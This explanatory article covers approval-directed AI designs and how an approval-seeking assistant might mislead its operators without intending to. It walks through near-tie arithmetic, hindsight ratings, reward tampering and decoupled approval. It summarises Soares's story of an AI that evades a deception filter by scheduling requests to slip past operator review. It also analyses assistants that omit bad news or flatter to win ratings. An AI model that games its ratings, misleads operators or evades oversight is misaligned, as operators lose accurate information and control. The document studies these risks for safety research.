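# Can an AI lead its overseers to harmful conclusions without meaning to? Manipulation by an assistant that seeks only approval

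## An assistant that does only what its operator approves of

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that aims to build systems that try to do what their operators want. An operator is the person who instructs an AI assistant, judges its work and acts on what it says; older texts often say "overseer" or "user". From 2014 on, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed a family of designs in which the assistant chooses each action according to whether its operator would approve of it, instead of pursuing a goal of its own in the world. The designs respond to an old worry that a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to deceive the people who might correct it. Hardly anyone approves of being deceived at their own expense, so an assistant that does only what its operator would approve of ought not to deceive its operator.

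An operator might approve of every sentence of a report, and every step of the reasoning behind it, and still come away with a false belief and act on it. Since at least 2018, people who take approval-based designs seriously have disagreed about how much that matters.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano introduced the basic design in *Approval directed agents* (2014) with two characters, a human called Hugh and an artificial agent called Arthur. For each available action a, Arthur estimates V(a), the rating Hugh would give that action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected V(a). A goal-directed agent instead uses a function U that scores states of the world, and it picks the action whose expected consequences score highest on U.

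In chess, a goal-directed program plays the move that wins, whether or not anybody understands why. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best after long thought, which may be worse. Christiano concedes that Arthur's decisions can be no better than the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, but he thinks several things make this limit less severe. Arthur predicts Hugh's rating, so Hugh seldom has to give one and can oversee many Arthurs at once. The Hugh in the prediction can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a moment, with computers, assistants and hindsight to help him. He can also judge smaller steps, rating how the chess program explores the tree of possible moves instead of rating the final move. Billions of small, well-judged choices might then add up to a system much smarter than Hugh.

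Arthur has no reason to care about anything Hugh's ratings ignore, so a lot depends on how Hugh assigns them. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Hugh has to lower the rating for taking the risk itself, or rate a collapse so badly that a 1% chance of it outweighs the convenience of crossing.

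According to Christiano's later essay *Abstract approval-direction*, Hugh can judge an action well if he knows what the AI system itself knows, whereas judging whether a whole future is good might take more wisdom than anyone has. If one of two boxes holds a diamond, Hugh only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence and at least as much time to think as Arthur has. This makes the design far more practical, because people can make such judgements with the help of existing AI systems and use the results as training data. It also means that Hugh may be learning the evidence from an AI's account of it. Christiano lists as a big open question whether such a process leaves the human well enough informed to judge.

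### Why approval looks safe

Approval-directed agents belong to a wider class that Christiano, in *Act based agents*, calls act-based. The class also includes systems that imitate what the operator would tell them to do. All of them serve the operator's short-term preferences about what the system should do next, and leave the long-term aims to the operator. A note titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains that the relevant preference is what you would want to happen soon if you could think about it for a long time. In the note's example, the chess program AlphaZero has a long-term preference to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network immediately proposes, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it settles on after an enormous search.

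Christiano expects such agents to be safe even if they misunderstand people badly. Human values are intricate, and an AI system will probably learn them imperfectly, but even a crude model of a person predicts that the person objects to harm and to lies. Christiano thinks any roughly correct model will lead an agent to ask the user what to do and to refrain from manipulating them. In his view, a designer only has to achieve one of a very wide range of good-enough behaviours, because they all lead to the same outcome in the end.

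Christiano also expects mistakes in the set-up to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur turns out lazy, whereas a goal-directed agent with the wrong goal would have a motive to hide the problem. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, builds on a discussion by Abram Demski to distinguish two kinds of agent. One maximises the output of a human's evaluation, and will manipulate the human to raise it. The other submits its plans to the human as he is now, before any manipulation, so a plan to brainwash him scores terribly. Byrnes compares the second agent to someone who greatly admires an honest man. Tricking his hero into thinking well of him might work, but he doesn't want to do it because he can imagine what the hero would think of the trick.

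Byrnes doubts the training methods Christiano proposed for building such agents, and he also raises two unsolved problems with the idea itself, both taken from Demski. First, a real person can't judge millions of plans inside the machine, so a learned substitute must do it, and its judgements may differ from the person's. Second, the person's own judgement is limited, because he can't evaluate a plan in terms he has never heard of. Christiano had already accepted a version of this second problem when he wrote that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, and that the users have to be wise for the agents to behave wisely.

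### Approving the reasoning as well as the result

An agent that predicts Hugh's ratings well may find actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake, because he doesn't understand them. Simple approval-direction gives Arthur no reason to avoid those actions. Christiano proposes applying the same rule to the agent's internal reasoning. Arthur should perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, not just because it helps to find a highly rated action. Hugh would reject a search for blunders in his own judgement, so an agent built this way wouldn't go looking for them. *Abstract approval-direction* gives each internal decision i its own approval function Vᵢ, alongside the V that scores the final action. Approved-of cognition is reasoning that meets this standard at each step. The standard can't cover the lowest-level operations, since a program moves data between registers because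 the next instruction requires it, and checking each move for approval would itself require moving data.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes something like a tax audit for checking the reasoning of an assistant that thinks faster than its operator. Training rewards the assistant for explaining its actions comprehensibly and in as much detail as anyone asks for. At random intervals, the operator examines the explanations thoroughly and severely penalises anything subversive. Zhu admits that the explanations are not guaranteed to match the assistant's actual cognition. He expects honesty because thorough lies are harder to keep consistent under questioning, but he considers producing comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary cognition a major open problem.

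Christiano hopes this approach will produce corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (2017) describes a corrigible system as one that helps its operators find out whether they built the right AI and fix what they got wrong. It keeps them informed about its behaviour, helps them make better decisions and clarify what they want, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. This is much broader than the word's frequent use by other writers for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch. An act-based agent should have these traits simply because people want them. For example, it shuts down when someone presses the button because that person prefers it to. Christiano also claims that corrigibility reinforces itself, since a system that only roughly understands its operator's preferences can still infer that the operator would like it to understand them better.

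The concept still lacks a precise definition. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that if there is a useful concept here, it "has definitely not been pinned down yet". He also said he knew of no training regime he would trust to produce it.

The 2017 essay relies heavily on one step. Christiano argues that if an agent is considering an action precisely because it is manipulative, it shouldn't be hard to predict that the overseer will object. That is plausible, but it covers only actions that the agent considers because they are manipulative.

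### Three ways to mislead an operator

Suppose the director of a small charity asks an assistant whether to spend the charity's reserves on a building. The building is cheap and close to the families the charity serves, but it stands on a flood plain.

An assistant might intend to deceive the director. For example, a fault in its training might have given it the aim of closing as many purchases as possible, and it leaves out the flood risk because the director wouldn't buy otherwise. Christiano's argument applies in full to this case, because the director would object to the plan if told about it, and even a crude model of the director could predict that.

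A rating-seeking assistant has no stake in the purchase, but it has learned in training that people who have fallen in love with a building give lower ratings to answers that contain bad news. So it too leaves out the flood risk, in order to get a high rating. Approval of the final answer doesn't prevent this and may well encourage it. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano grants that training on human ratings gives a system an incentive to produce actions that distort a person's judgement as soon as the person looks at them. Approval of the reasoning is supposed to prevent the omission, because the director would not endorse either the omission or the thought "she won't like this, so drop it".

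An assistant with neither aim might write a report that covers the flood risk accurately, but in the insurance section, after four pages on price and location. It opens with location because reports on buildings usually do, not because anything in it favours that order for its effect on the director. She would have rated a report that opened with the flood risk just as highly. She approves of the report, feels confident and buys the building, and two winters later the charity has lost its reserves.

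In his guide, Zhu raises this possibility with the much more lurid example of an assistant that accidentally persuades its operator to become a suicide bomber while thinking only in ways the operator approves of. He suggests that the operator's standards for acceptable reasoning may leave some aspects of that reasoning unconstrained, and that through these a process with no hostile intent could lead the operator to almost any conclusion.

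Unintentional misleading is hard to notice because the usual checks look for false statements or hidden motives, and here there are neither. A fact-checker finds that every sentence in the report on the building is true. An auditor who asks why location came first gets an honest answer that matches the assistant's reasoning. Christiano expected someone to notice a careless specification quickly, but here the person best placed to notice is the director, and she is the one with the mistaken belief. His definition of alignment doesn't rule the case out either. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* he counts a system as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and he allows that such a system can make errors, including moral and psychological ones.

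The example of the charity's director doesn't settle much, because the director was easily misled. A more careful reader would have asked for the risks first. Approval in Christiano's sense is also what an operator would say after long consideration, which may be much more demanding than what a busy person says after one reading. Suppose, then, that an operator, given ample time, would approve of every thought behind an assistant's answer and every sentence in it. Can that operator still end up with a harmful belief that the evidence available to the assistant doesn't warrant? This can happen only if at least two answers would earn the same considered approval but leave the operator believing different things.

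## How approval can leave the operator's beliefs undetermined

In 2018, Zhu set out the worry at much greater length in a post about what he called a superintelligent messiah. He first imagines a human messiah, an extraordinarily wise and charismatic man who listens to his followers' criticisms and tries to improve. The man is open about his intentions and helps his followers understand what they want. He never has to forbid them anything, because they wish so strongly to do as he says. Zhu thinks this man fits Christiano's description of corrigibility, even though he might decide that everyone should drink cyanide and his followers might happily drink it.

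Zhu thinks a corrigible superintelligence would greatly improve human life and wouldn't kill everyone, but that it might still waste most of the good the future could have held.

### A machine that everyone approves of

In Zhu's story, the world is close to destroying itself when a small team builds an artificial general intelligence that tries its hardest to act only in ways its operators would approve of. It calms the world's conflicts and develops technology that cures disease, ends hunger and lets people move their minds into a virtual world. Some people resist until they see that those who have moved live as they did before, only more richly, and soon 90% of humanity has joined. The residents ask the machine to make their world awesome, and it lets them exchange knowledge instantly and raise their own intelligence as far as they like. A few years later, they have all decided to spend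 eternity in blissful calm, each on a vast lotus throne.

Back on Earth, the last moral philosopher notices that wild animals are suffering and asks his own copy of the machine to help. It says it could upload the animals, but that would take computing power it is using to keep the humans blissful. He protests that those people would have cared about the animals if they had thought about it. The machine agrees, but says they never did, and now they would strongly disapprove of any disturbance. When he asks how its builders let this happen, it answers that it only meant people to develop in ways they would continue to endorse. It also says it didn't foresee this outcome far in advance, and that because people trusted its judgement at every step, it felt comfortable trusting its own. The philosopher agrees to wait until his share of the universe's computing power is large enough to save the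 animals. The machine eventually saves them, then runs quintillions of simulations of tortured beings to work out how best to keep the humans happy.

The machine in this story never tries to mislead anyone. People trust it because it has helped them, and it relies on its own conclusions because they trust it, so nothing outside corrects an error that the people and the machine share. Their approval also doesn't determine which subjects the machine raises. In the early years, the operators would presumably have been just as happy with a machine that mentioned wild animals, but nothing in the design made it do so.

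The story is weak evidence because it requires people of hugely increased intelligence to go for years without any of them raising an obvious moral question. A commenter asked Zhu why people with so much more time to think would choose so much worse than people today, a question that is part of a wider dispute about how severe the problem is. The argument in the comments clarified the mechanism more than the story did.

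### Does "choose the best" leave anything open?

Zhu's post originally claimed that the machine would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. His critic in the comments replied that the machine picks actions that a human would approve of highly when shown them, not actions that will bring it more approval later. Zhu withdrew the claim but was still worried, because he thought optimising for high approval now "leaves a huge number of variables unconstrained".

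The critic couldn't see what this meant, since saying that a system optimises X already fully describes what it does. If the machine chooses its behaviour for its effect on people, corrigibility is meant to rule out exactly that, whatever the machine believes about its own motives. If it doesn't, the critic didn't understand where the problem came from.

Zhu answered with an example in which someone tells you to keep an infant alive in the wilderness and adds that you will have failed if you aim at any other effect on it. He said he would be extremely confused about how to proceed. The critic thought the instruction to maximise the infant's chance of survival was perfectly clear, because it picks out an action and leaves no degrees of freedom, just as "choose the action with the highest expected f" does.

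Another participant pointed out that the action that best keeps someone alive may well be manipulative. If a user asks an AI to help him survive, the AI might convert him to a religion because a church would give him a support group, and the overseer might mistake this for education. The critic agreed that maximising survival would involve manipulation but said nobody had proposed doing that, and was still confused about the unconstrained variables.

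Much of the confusion comes from the word "unconstrained", which can mean two things. Suppose a Finnish-speaking family and a Portuguese-speaking family both offer to take in Zhu's infant, and the Finnish family's house is slightly warmer. Maximising survival means placing the child with the Finnish family, which also settles which language the child will speak. In the critic's sense, then, the language is constrained. But the instruction to maximise survival isn't about language, and the child would have spoken Portuguese if the other house had been warmer. Zhu is worried about variables like this, whose values follow from the objective only by accident. If the houses are equally warm, or the person choosing can't measure the difference, the instruction doesn't settle the language even in the critic's sense.

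Zhu explained it differently. He pictured several systems that all try hard to do X and all seem to succeed, but by methods that lead to very different outcomes. He thought a person who enthusiastically endorses each of a series of suggestions could end up in a massive range of outcomes, most of them undesirable. He offered this as an intuition and gave no argument for "most". He also asked what else the machine would try to optimise once it had satisfied the demand for approval. This made his claim sound stronger than it needs to be, because the machine needs no further aim to affect the outcome, just as the infant ends up speaking one language or the other even if nobody has any aim concerning languages.

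The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a similar but stronger claim about optimisation in general. He warns that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, the system will often push the others to extreme values. People who study neural networks have objected that this fits deep learning badly, because a network's parameters mostly don't become extreme during training. We can infer little from this about how a network's answers affect readers, but the objection is still a useful caution. A variable that the objective ignores goes to an extreme when pushing it there helps the objective. Otherwise, some other process determines its value, which may be wrong even if it is moderate.

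### Near-ties

The dispute becomes easier to judge with some notation. For each answer x that an assistant could give, let A(x) be the operator's considered approval of it, and let B(x) be the operator's degree of belief in some claim after reading it. Let w be the warranted belief, the degree of belief that the evidence available to the assistant supports. If M is the highest approval that any answer would earn, then the near-tie for a margin ε is the set

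N(ε) = {x : A(x) ≥ M − ε}.

The assistant has to work with an estimate of A. If the estimate can be wrong by up to e in either direction, the best answer has an estimated approval of at least M − e. If the assistant picks some other answer x, the estimate for x must be at least as high, and the true approval of x can be at most e below its estimate, so A(x) is at least M − 2e. An assistant that maximises its estimate therefore always picks an answer from N(2e), but maximising guarantees nothing more about which answer it picks.

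The critic is right that if the assistant knows approval A perfectly and one answer beats all the others, choosing the best answer fixes the operator's belief B. When the estimate of A is imperfect or two answers tie exactly, the choice depends on a tie-breaker, which may be chance, a habit from training or an error in the estimate. Even a perfect maximiser brings the operator to the warranted belief w only if approval falls as B moves away from w.

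The potential harm depends on how much B varies within the near-tie. If every answer in N(2e) leaves the operator close to w, the tie-breaker hardly matters. Approval protects the operator's beliefs when every seriously misleading answer loses more than 2e in approval. Zhu's worry therefore depends on the empirical premise that answers have free variables, which are features such as order or emphasis that change B a good deal while barely changing A.

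### Four briefings

In an invented example, a hospital manager asks an assistant whether a plan to move forty patients to a new building in one weekend is safe. The assistant's evidence supports a probability of 0.60 that it is. The assistant could give her any of four briefings. Three of them, the confident, plain and cautious briefings, contain the same facts, all of them true.

| Briefing | What it opens with | Approval | Her belief that the plan is safe |
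|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Two successful rehearsals | 9.10 | 0.85 |
| Plain | The evidence in date order | 9.10 | 0.55 |
| Cautious | A lift that has failed twice this year | 9.08 | 0.40 |
| False | A safety inspection that never happened | 6.0 | — |

The assistant's estimate of her approval can be wrong by 0.05, so the near-tie includes every briefing that scores at least 9.00. The false briefing scores three points too low for an error of that size to matter. The assistant therefore won't lie to her, which is what Christiano wanted approval to achieve. But the other three briefings score too close together for the assistant to choose between them by approval.

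The manager will go ahead only if her confidence is above 0.80. The evidence warrants a confidence of 0.60, so going ahead would be a mistake even if the move turned out well.

If the assistant chooses among the three truthful briefings at random, the operator's average belief is (0.85 + 0.55 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.60. She still goes ahead a third of the time, because she reads one briefing, not the average of three. If training has given the assistant a habit of confident prose, she reads the confident briefing every time, believes 0.85, and goes ahead. Suppose she makes a hundred such decisions and forty of the plans are unsafe. With random choice, she goes ahead about 33 times, about 13 of them with unsafe plans. With the habit, she goes ahead all hundred times, including with the forty unsafe plans.

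Errors in the approval estimate can also break the tie. Suppose the error for each briefing is independent and equally likely to take any value between −0.05 and +0.05. The cautious briefing then has the highest estimate about 17% of the time, and the confident and plain briefings about 41% each. Her average belief rises to 0.65, and she wrongly goes ahead 41% of the time. The cautious briefing is chosen less often because it is slightly less pleasant to read, which lowers its approval by 0.02, and not because anything in this version favours confidence itself.

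A steady error does more damage. If the estimate overrates confident prose by 0.03 and is otherwise perfect, the assistant chooses the confident briefing every time. The error is within the stated tolerance of 0.05, so a developer who checked the estimate against the manager's real ratings would call it accurate.

Random choice gives an accurate average here only because of the numbers in the example. If the cautious briefing had left her at 0.70 instead of 0.40, the average would have been 0.70. The assistant chooses at random among the answers it considers, and there is no general reason for those to centre on the truth. A confident habit can also be a better tie-breaker than chance. If the manager needed only 0.50 to go ahead, the evidence would justify going ahead. The habit would then lead her to the right decision every time, while random choice would hold her back in the third of cases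 where she read the cautious briefing.

The habit's errors are harder to catch, though, because they all go in the same direction. If the manager asks for a second, independent briefing, an assistant that chooses at random gives her a different one two times out of three, and the disagreement might make her suspicious. An assistant with the habit gives her the confident briefing again, and she may well take it as confirmation. It also pushes every other hospital manager who asks about a similar plan in the same direction.

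### Can better approval break the tie?

One remedy is to estimate approval more precisely. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a line of work by Christiano and Ajeya Cotra that chains approval-directed agents in a hierarchy, so that the person at the top gives more accurate approvals. This would help against answers that an operator rates highly by mistake, but greater precision makes the hospital manager's decisions worse. The error has to fall below 0.01 to exclude the cautious briefing reliably. The confident and plain briefings then remain, with exactly equal scores however precise the estimate becomes. Choosing randomly between those two gives an average belief of 0.70, and she goes ahead half the time instead of a third, because the only briefing removed is the one that would have made her more careful.

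A more thorough search creates a different danger. Among millions of candidate briefings, ties at the top are less likely, and the winner may lead by a fraction of a point because it is more persuasive. Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, an entry on an explanatory website, concedes that a system that maximises approval seeks out such proposals, including extreme ones that take over the overseer's computer as soon as someone views them. It replies that approval applies to actions rather than their consequences, which limits the problem to things like deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer. That reply is reasonable for an assistant that searches for such proposals, but the hospital's assistant considered only four briefings and did not search for persuasive ones.

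The other remedy is to make approval depend on the belief a briefing produces. Suppose the manager, after long thought, would deduct 0.6 points for each unit of gap between the belief a briefing gives her and the belief the evidence supports. The plain briefing would then score 9.07, the cautious one 8.96 and the confident one 8.95. The plain briefing leads by more than 0.10, so even a very unlucky pair of errors can't give either of the others a higher score. The penalty is tiny on a ten-point scale, and someone who believes in considered approval will say that any sensible manager would deduct at least that much if she thought about it properly.

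This reply may be right for many everyday questions. A manager with a week to spare could read the facts in several orders, notice that her confidence changed, and give a lower rating to the briefing that had swayed her most. But she can tell how far a briefing misled her only if she knows what the evidence supports, and she asked the assistant because she didn't know. She also reaches her considered verdict by reading things in some order, possibly with an assistant's help. Zhu told his critic that the crux for him was whether human reflection is robust. If it were, he said, seeking approval now would leave few important variables unconstrained and would lead to very good outcomes by default.

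A later essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that even people's goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, and that it is very hard to find a principled line between changing them well, by giving counsel or information, and changing them badly. If this is right, further reflection won't always return the manager to fixed goals by which she can judge the briefings. The argument that long consideration provides safety is stronger for a question like the lifts, where she can check the evidence herself, than for a question about what the hospital ought to value.

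Weighting is also a problem, because the penalty for inaccuracy goes into the same total as clarity, tact and brevity. Suppose she deducts a full point for each unit of error, but likes confident prose enough to give that briefing 9.40 before the deduction. It ends up at 9.15, ahead of the plain briefing at 9.05. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) criticizes methods that train a model on human or AI ratings for collapsing every norm into one learned score. Nothing guarantees that obeying an off-switch, for instance, will outweigh performance on the task when the two conflict. Accuracy has no such guarantee either, so even a manager who cares about it may prefer a less accurate answer overall.

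### Approving every step

Christiano's main safeguard is to apply approval to the reasoning as well as the answer. The operator could then object to whatever thought put the rehearsals first, but a sequence of thoughts can have a property that none of the individual thoughts has. A sceptic who responded to Zhu's FAQ had a related doubt about Christiano's research agenda, and questioned whether corrigibility has a simple core that people could find by looking for thought processes that seem corrigible over short ranges.

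*Deep Deceptiveness* (Nate Soares, posting as So8res, 2023) tells a story about how harmless thoughts can add up to a deception. An AI is helping to design something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions for experiments to a human-run laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, so any thought it recognises as deceptive shuts down early.

The AI is about to send an unusually long batch of instructions. It uses a technique that has worked well before, simplifying the plan and looking for flaws in the simple version. It notices that long messages cause long delays at the laboratory, and infers a more than 1% chance that this one will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays actually come from the operators reading the messages and deciding whether to throw them out, but the AI can't consider this because thinking about operator review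 is a step towards deceiving the operators. It can still investigate delays in general, and it finds that they depend on the message's length and novelty and on the style of questions the operators have been asking that day, but then its thinking begins to stall.

A separate process inside the AI monitors for stalled thinking. When it detects a stall, it translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted connections, the format the AI uses for strategy games and for routing traffic. Some points represent operators, and some weights represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's messages. A search through this network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests before the long one. The filter against deception has never had to work on abstract networks, so it doesn't react. Extending it to them might damage the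 AI's ability to play games or route traffic.

Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real systems to think like this. He argues more generally that deceiving the operators really would help the AI finish its task, and that a system good at finding useful facts will tend to find this one by some route. To prevent this, he says, developers must either build an AI for which deception would not serve any of its local goals, or make sure it never combines its techniques in a way that exploits the usefulness of deception. He thinks the second option would take a much deeper understanding of the AI's mind than people expect to need.

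Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, raised several objections to a draft. He said that most people who want honest AI plan to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, not just to penalise deceptive behaviour. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who did seem to propose only penalties, and that shallow training in honest reporting would run into similar trouble. Xu also asked why the AI would get round its training through an abstract network rather than something far more mundane, which Soares granted was a fair question.

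Other readers disagreed about whether a trained aversion to deception could mature into a desire for honesty. A person who once burned a hand flinches from a hot stove, and may later avoid it deliberately. An AI that flinches from deception might likewise come to want honesty. One commenter doubted this because the early flinches would match whatever crude signs of deception the training had used, and the AI would have to reflect a great deal on what those flinches were really about. The commenter thought such reflection would first lead the AI to follow the course described in Soares's story. Another reader, summarising the argument, compared the trained barriers to odd facts about the world that make some plans hard to carry out, which a capable search will tend to work around. This reader found it plausible that people were missing the point but had some doubts about it.

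Xu's first objection is a good reason not to use the story to dismiss approved-of cognition. Soares's AI evades an automatic filter, but an operator who understood the network, including the weights for how carefully each person checks messages, would object at once. Soares says that his post is not a reply to proposals in which an AI faithfully explains its thoughts. If an operator can follow every step, the laboratory is fairly safe from this trick.

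The hospital briefing is harder to catch this way because, like the report on the charity's building, it contains no step the operator would object to. Soares's first way out doesn't help either, because the manager ends up at 0.85 even though the assistant gains nothing by misleading her.

Small choices can also accumulate. Suppose the assistant makes twelve independent choices of wording and order, and each one multiplies or divides the manager's odds that the plan is safe by 1.1. If she starts with a belief of 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1, one choice in the confident direction raises her belief only to about 0.62, and she could examine that choice closely and not mind it. If all twelve go that way, her belief reaches about 0.82 and she moves the patients. If even one goes the other way, her belief stays just below 0.80. If the assistant made each choice by coin toss, all twelve would favour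 confidence in one of every 4,096 briefings on average. If it habitually favoured confidence nine times out of ten, this would happen in 28% of briefings. An auditor who looked at any single choice would see the same harmless preference in both cases.

A defender of approved-of cognition can reply that the operator can also want the assistant to have thoughts it wouldn't otherwise have. At each point, the assistant is supposed to think the thought she would rate highest, and before it sends the briefing this might well be "compare how confident this draft will make her with what the evidence supports". If she would prefer that thought to any alternative by a clear margin, the assistant will make the comparison and can correct the combined drift from all twelve choices.

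The assistant would then predict how each draft would change her mind and choose between them on that basis. Zhu's critic had said that corrigibility excludes choosing behaviour for its effect on people. If the assistant doesn't choose this way, a tie-breaker determines what she believes. If it does, it steers her towards its own estimate of the truth, and she depends on that estimate being right.

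## When seeking approval becomes steering the person who approves

An assistant that predicts how each briefing will change the hospital manager's mind could use those predictions to find the briefing that will please her most. Whether training rewards this depends a lot on when she gives her rating.

### Before the answer or after it

Write A(x | m) for the rating the manager gives answer x when she is in state of mind m. Let m₀ be her state of mind before she receives any answer, and m(x) her state of mind after answer x has had its effect on her. A designer could give the assistant either of these objectives:

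After the fact: choose x to maximise A(x | m(x)).

Beforehand: choose x to maximise A(x | m₀).

Byrnes distinguished these two kinds of agent. In the first formula, x appears twice, so the assistant can score well either by answering well or by making her easier to please. In the second, the assistant gains nothing by changing her.

Suppose a third briefing, alongside the plain and confident ones, leaves out the lift's two failures. If the overseer rates the briefings before reading them, she rates a full description of each, including what it omits, but if she rates them afterwards, she rates only what she has read, and she rates good news more generously.

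| Briefing | Rating beforehand | Rating after reading | Her belief that the plan is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.10 | 9.10 | 0.55 |
| Confident | 9.10 | 9.70 | 0.85 |
| Leaves out the lift | 5.00 | 9.80 | 0.95 |

An assistant that maximises her rating after the fact leaves out the lift, although she would have given that briefing 5.00 if she had known. If the assistant is scored on her judgement beforehand instead, it no longer has that reason to sway her, and the briefing without the lift loses by more than four points. But the plain and confident briefings still score almost the same, and the confident one still takes her past the 0.80 at which she moves the patients.

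The AI theorist Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if achieving a system's goal involves its users, the system has by default a reason to optimise them too. For example, a system that follows instructions is more likely to succeed when the instructions are easy, so it gains by getting its user to give easier ones. Suppose a designer tells a system to maximise the probability that it carries out its user's instructions, and lets those instructions vary with what the system does. The designer has then told it to optimise the user, whether or not anyone meant that. Telling the system to maximise the user's rating has the same effect. The remedy is to fix the user's response outside the maximisation, as the beforehand objective does with m₀.

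The difference grows when the system acts repeatedly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores each exposure at −100, but one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that goes by Bob's opinion at the time shows him the material every time, because this earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three rounds and more over a longer run. A system that goes by his original opinion leaves him alone, because the same three exposures would earn −300.

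But Bob's original opinion isn't always worth preserving. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the beforehand rule makes it show him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging unhealthy thought patterns because its client endorsed them at the start, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

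A designer could also wait longer to ask for the operator's approval, until the operator has seen the results of acting on the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from customers simulated by a language model, who might need, for example, a television with 8K resolution. When the customers rated the chat as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, because the chatbots learned to claim features the products lacked. When the customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the chat, satisfaction and value both rose. Training on hindsight ratings also did better in a separate study with human participants.

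Hindsight could even break the manager's near-tie. Her threshold of 0.80 implies that she loses four times as much from an unsafe move as she gains from a safe one. If the confident briefing leads her to go ahead with a hundred plans, sixty of them safe, she gains 60 and loses 160. The plain briefing leaves her confidence at 0.55, below the threshold, so she would have moved nobody and lost nothing. If she rated the briefings after seeing the outcomes, and could trace those outcomes back to what she had read, she would rate the plain one much higher.

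Ratings are hard to collect in advance when the action consists of words. The manager can't read a briefing to rate it beforehand, because reading it already changes her. The assistant has to predict her rating instead. If it learned to predict from ratings she gave after reading earlier briefings, its predictions will also reflect those briefings' effects on her.

### Asking about a different action

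In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high ones. This causes problems when an action can also corrupt the reward. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied, and that might gradually turn the user into someone who gives high ratings easily.

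In one scheme, an agent describes its next action to a person, gets a rating and only then acts. The action can't corrupt a rating that already exists, but someone has to be available at every step, which makes the scheme impractical. Decoupled approval achieves a similar effect without making the agent wait for a rating before it acts. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other. The person's answer then raises or lowers the probability of the action the agent asked about.

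Suppose a cleaning robot can either tidy up or press a button that adds 10 to its owner's next rating. Without the button's effect, she rates tidying at 5 and pressing the button at 1. If the robot asks her to rate the action it has just taken, tidying earns 5 and pressing earns 11, so it learns to press the button. Suppose instead that it asks her to rate an action chosen independently of the one it took, and that it presses the button half the time. The button then adds an average of 5 to her rating of either action, so tidying earns 10 and pressing earns 6. Tidying still leads by four points, as it does in her honest ratings, so the robot learns to tidy.

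In general, the agent observes δ(k) + c, where δ(k) is the true approval of the action k that it asked about and c is the corruption from the action it took. Because it chose k independently of the action it took, c is the same on average for every k and doesn't affect how the actions compare on average.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional room where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent reads its feedback as a number encoded in the distance between two blocks, which it can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the true one by more than 10. They tried the approval methods with two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients.

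| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
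| Rewards the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that an agent disturbs the blocks in about 6% of episodes without gaining from it, so decoupling with policy gradients removed all the tampering that training had encouraged. The penalty didn't help, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and evaded the detector in 46% of episodes. Agents that asked about their own actions ignored later rewards. They tampered when the blocks were in their way but didn't seek them out. Most of these figures are averages of only two training runs, and the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so there was no human judge to influence.

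The mathematical guarantee holds only if corruption adds the same amount to every rating. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings of queries about those same actions. A persuasive briefing is a clear example. If the manager has to read the confident briefing to rate it, the query itself corrupts her rating, whichever briefing the assistant actually sent. Decoupling would protect her from an assistant that flatters her on Monday to raise all its ratings for the rest of the week, but not from a briefing that raises its own rating.

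### Taking belief out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change which effects of an action can count towards its score. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's political beliefs may be delicate. Few of us would trust a company to specify which beliefs its users should have, and a system that set out to change them could do a lot of damage. So the designer tries to give the system no reason to change users' beliefs, rather than rewarding it for the right ones.

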